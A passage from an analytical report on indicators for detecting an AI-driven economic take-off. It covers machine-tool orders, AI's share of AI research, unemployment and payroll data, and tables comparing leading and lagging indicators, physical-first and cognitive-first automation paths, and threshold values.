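Machine tools are the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape parts for other machines, and robot production cannot grow without them. Trade associations publish monthly order figures within weeks, and companies order the machines well before they use them, so orders change before production does. But orders also rise and fall with the car industry, so several years of rapid growth would be stronger evidence of a new stage than one good year, especially if machinery's share of the economy also rose, as it does in Binder's model. Stanford's tracker has no machine-tool series.

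### AI's share of AI research

Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in AI ability. One way to define it is:

Research share = human hours needed for the work AI does / human hours needed for all the research

One suggestion is that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI automates more than 50% of AI research or can complete several-week software projects by itself. Only the leading companies can measure the automated share of research well, and competition discourages them from publishing it. The delay before outsiders learn that AI has passed the 50% mark therefore depends on when a company chooses to disclose its figures.

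The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute for its share of research, because research also involves choosing questions and interpreting results. A low research share can mislead too, because it can rise quickly. Total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). If AI did 1% of research effort, and its effort grew tenfold each year while human effort grew by 4%, its share would rise to 9% after one year, 48% after two and 90% after three.

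Effort is not the same as progress, however, because experiments may still have to wait for computer chips.

### Unemployment and unrest

The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the number working or looking. Official figures appear soon after each month ends, but unemployment can lag far behind automation if companies stop hiring instead of dismissing people. The rate also rises in ordinary recessions and excludes people who have given up looking. Strikes, riots and votes can change before unemployment does, but they have many causes and can also lag behind automation. The Swing riots came 44 years after the threshing machine was invented.

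Payroll records can show changes in particular occupations earlier. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 American firms and shows the same decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

The sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the five-year period, so it would miss job losses caused by new AI companies driving older ones out of business. It would also give weak early warning of physical automation, because the least exposed fifth of occupations, which includes much manual work, accounts for only 6.4% of the workers.

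### Leading and lagging indicators

An indicator can be late because statisticians take time to publish it or because the economy takes time to respond. Unemployment figures, for example, appear quickly, but unemployment itself is a late effect.

| Indicator | Published after | Leading or lagging | Stage it marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons and robot trials | Days to months | Leading | Machines become able to do the work |
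| AI's share of AI research | Whenever companies disclose it | Leading | Start of an intelligence explosion |
| Real interest rates | Less than a day | Leading, if investors are right | Expected boom |
| Machine-tool orders | Weeks | Leading | Preparation for an industrial explosion |
| Robot stock | About nine months | Middle | Physical adoption |
| Electricity generation | About two months | Middle | Expansion of data centres or industry |
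| Workers per unit of output | One to six months | Middle | Automation of a particular sector |
| Share of tasks automated | No regular series | Middle | Automation of the whole economy |
| Unemployment | Days to weeks | Lagging | Social upheaval |
| Output, productivity and capital's share | One month to over a year | Lagging | Take-off well under way |

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several leading indicators continuously, because each is imperfect.

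### Telling the paths apart early

GDP, capital's share of income and unemployment could look much the same whether automation spreads first through physical industries or through cognitive work. The following indicators should differ between the two paths well before AGI.

| What to watch | Physical-first path | Cognitive-first path |
|---|---|---|
| Remote projects lasting several weeks | AI still fails most of them | AI completes most of them |
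| Robots at unfamiliar sites | They need little engineering or human help in several industries | Each site still takes months of engineering |
| Workers per unit of output | Falls first in warehouses, haulage and factories | Falls first in programming, bookkeeping and customer service |
| Robot doubling time | Shortens while people still do most AI research | Stays near eight years until AI does most AI research |

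Automation in a single sector would not show which path AI was following. Driverless lorries could spread because driving was easier to automate than other physical work, just as AI might automate programming long before management. Under one reasonable rule, chosen here for illustration, the path would be physical-first if at least three physical industries halved their workers per unit of output within five years while AI still failed most month-long remote projects, and cognitive-first if AI completed most of those projects before any physical industry had made such a cut.

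The tests needed to apply this rule are incomplete. METR's tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and two working weeks are 80 hours, so AI could pass the several-week mark before anyone had a good way to confirm it. Few companies publish how often people have to help their robots. California's robotaxi reports are an exception, and similar reports from warehouses and building sites would make it much easier to detect a physical-first path.

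### Stages, thresholds and latest values

The stages in the table need not occur in this order. The thresholds should hold for more than one year, since a recovery from a recession can briefly look like a take-off.

| Stage | Threshold | Origin of the threshold | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do long remote projects | Completes software projects of several weeks | Sarma and colleagues | Above 16 hours, METR's tests are unreliable |
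| AI research is mostly automated | More than 50% of research | Sarma and colleagues | AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, a much narrower measure |
| Cognitive take-off begins | AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, by 2022 value | Davidson | No agreed measurement |
| Physical industries are largely automated | Workers per unit of output fall by 90% in three industries | Illustrative | No sector is close, and only about 4.2% of mining trucks, drills and loaders are autonomous |
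| Robots build robots | Robot stock doubles in about a year | Davidson and Hadshar | About eight years |
| Industry shifts to making machines | Machinery exceeds 5% of American output | Illustrative | 1.1% |
| Social upheaval | Unemployment rises by five points within five years without a recession | Illustrative | No sign of widespread job losses in American payroll records |
| Slow take-off | World output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one | Christiano | Growth of about 3% a year, or 23 years to double |
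| Economic singularity | Output grows by more than 20% a year | Nordhaus | American growth is near its historical average |
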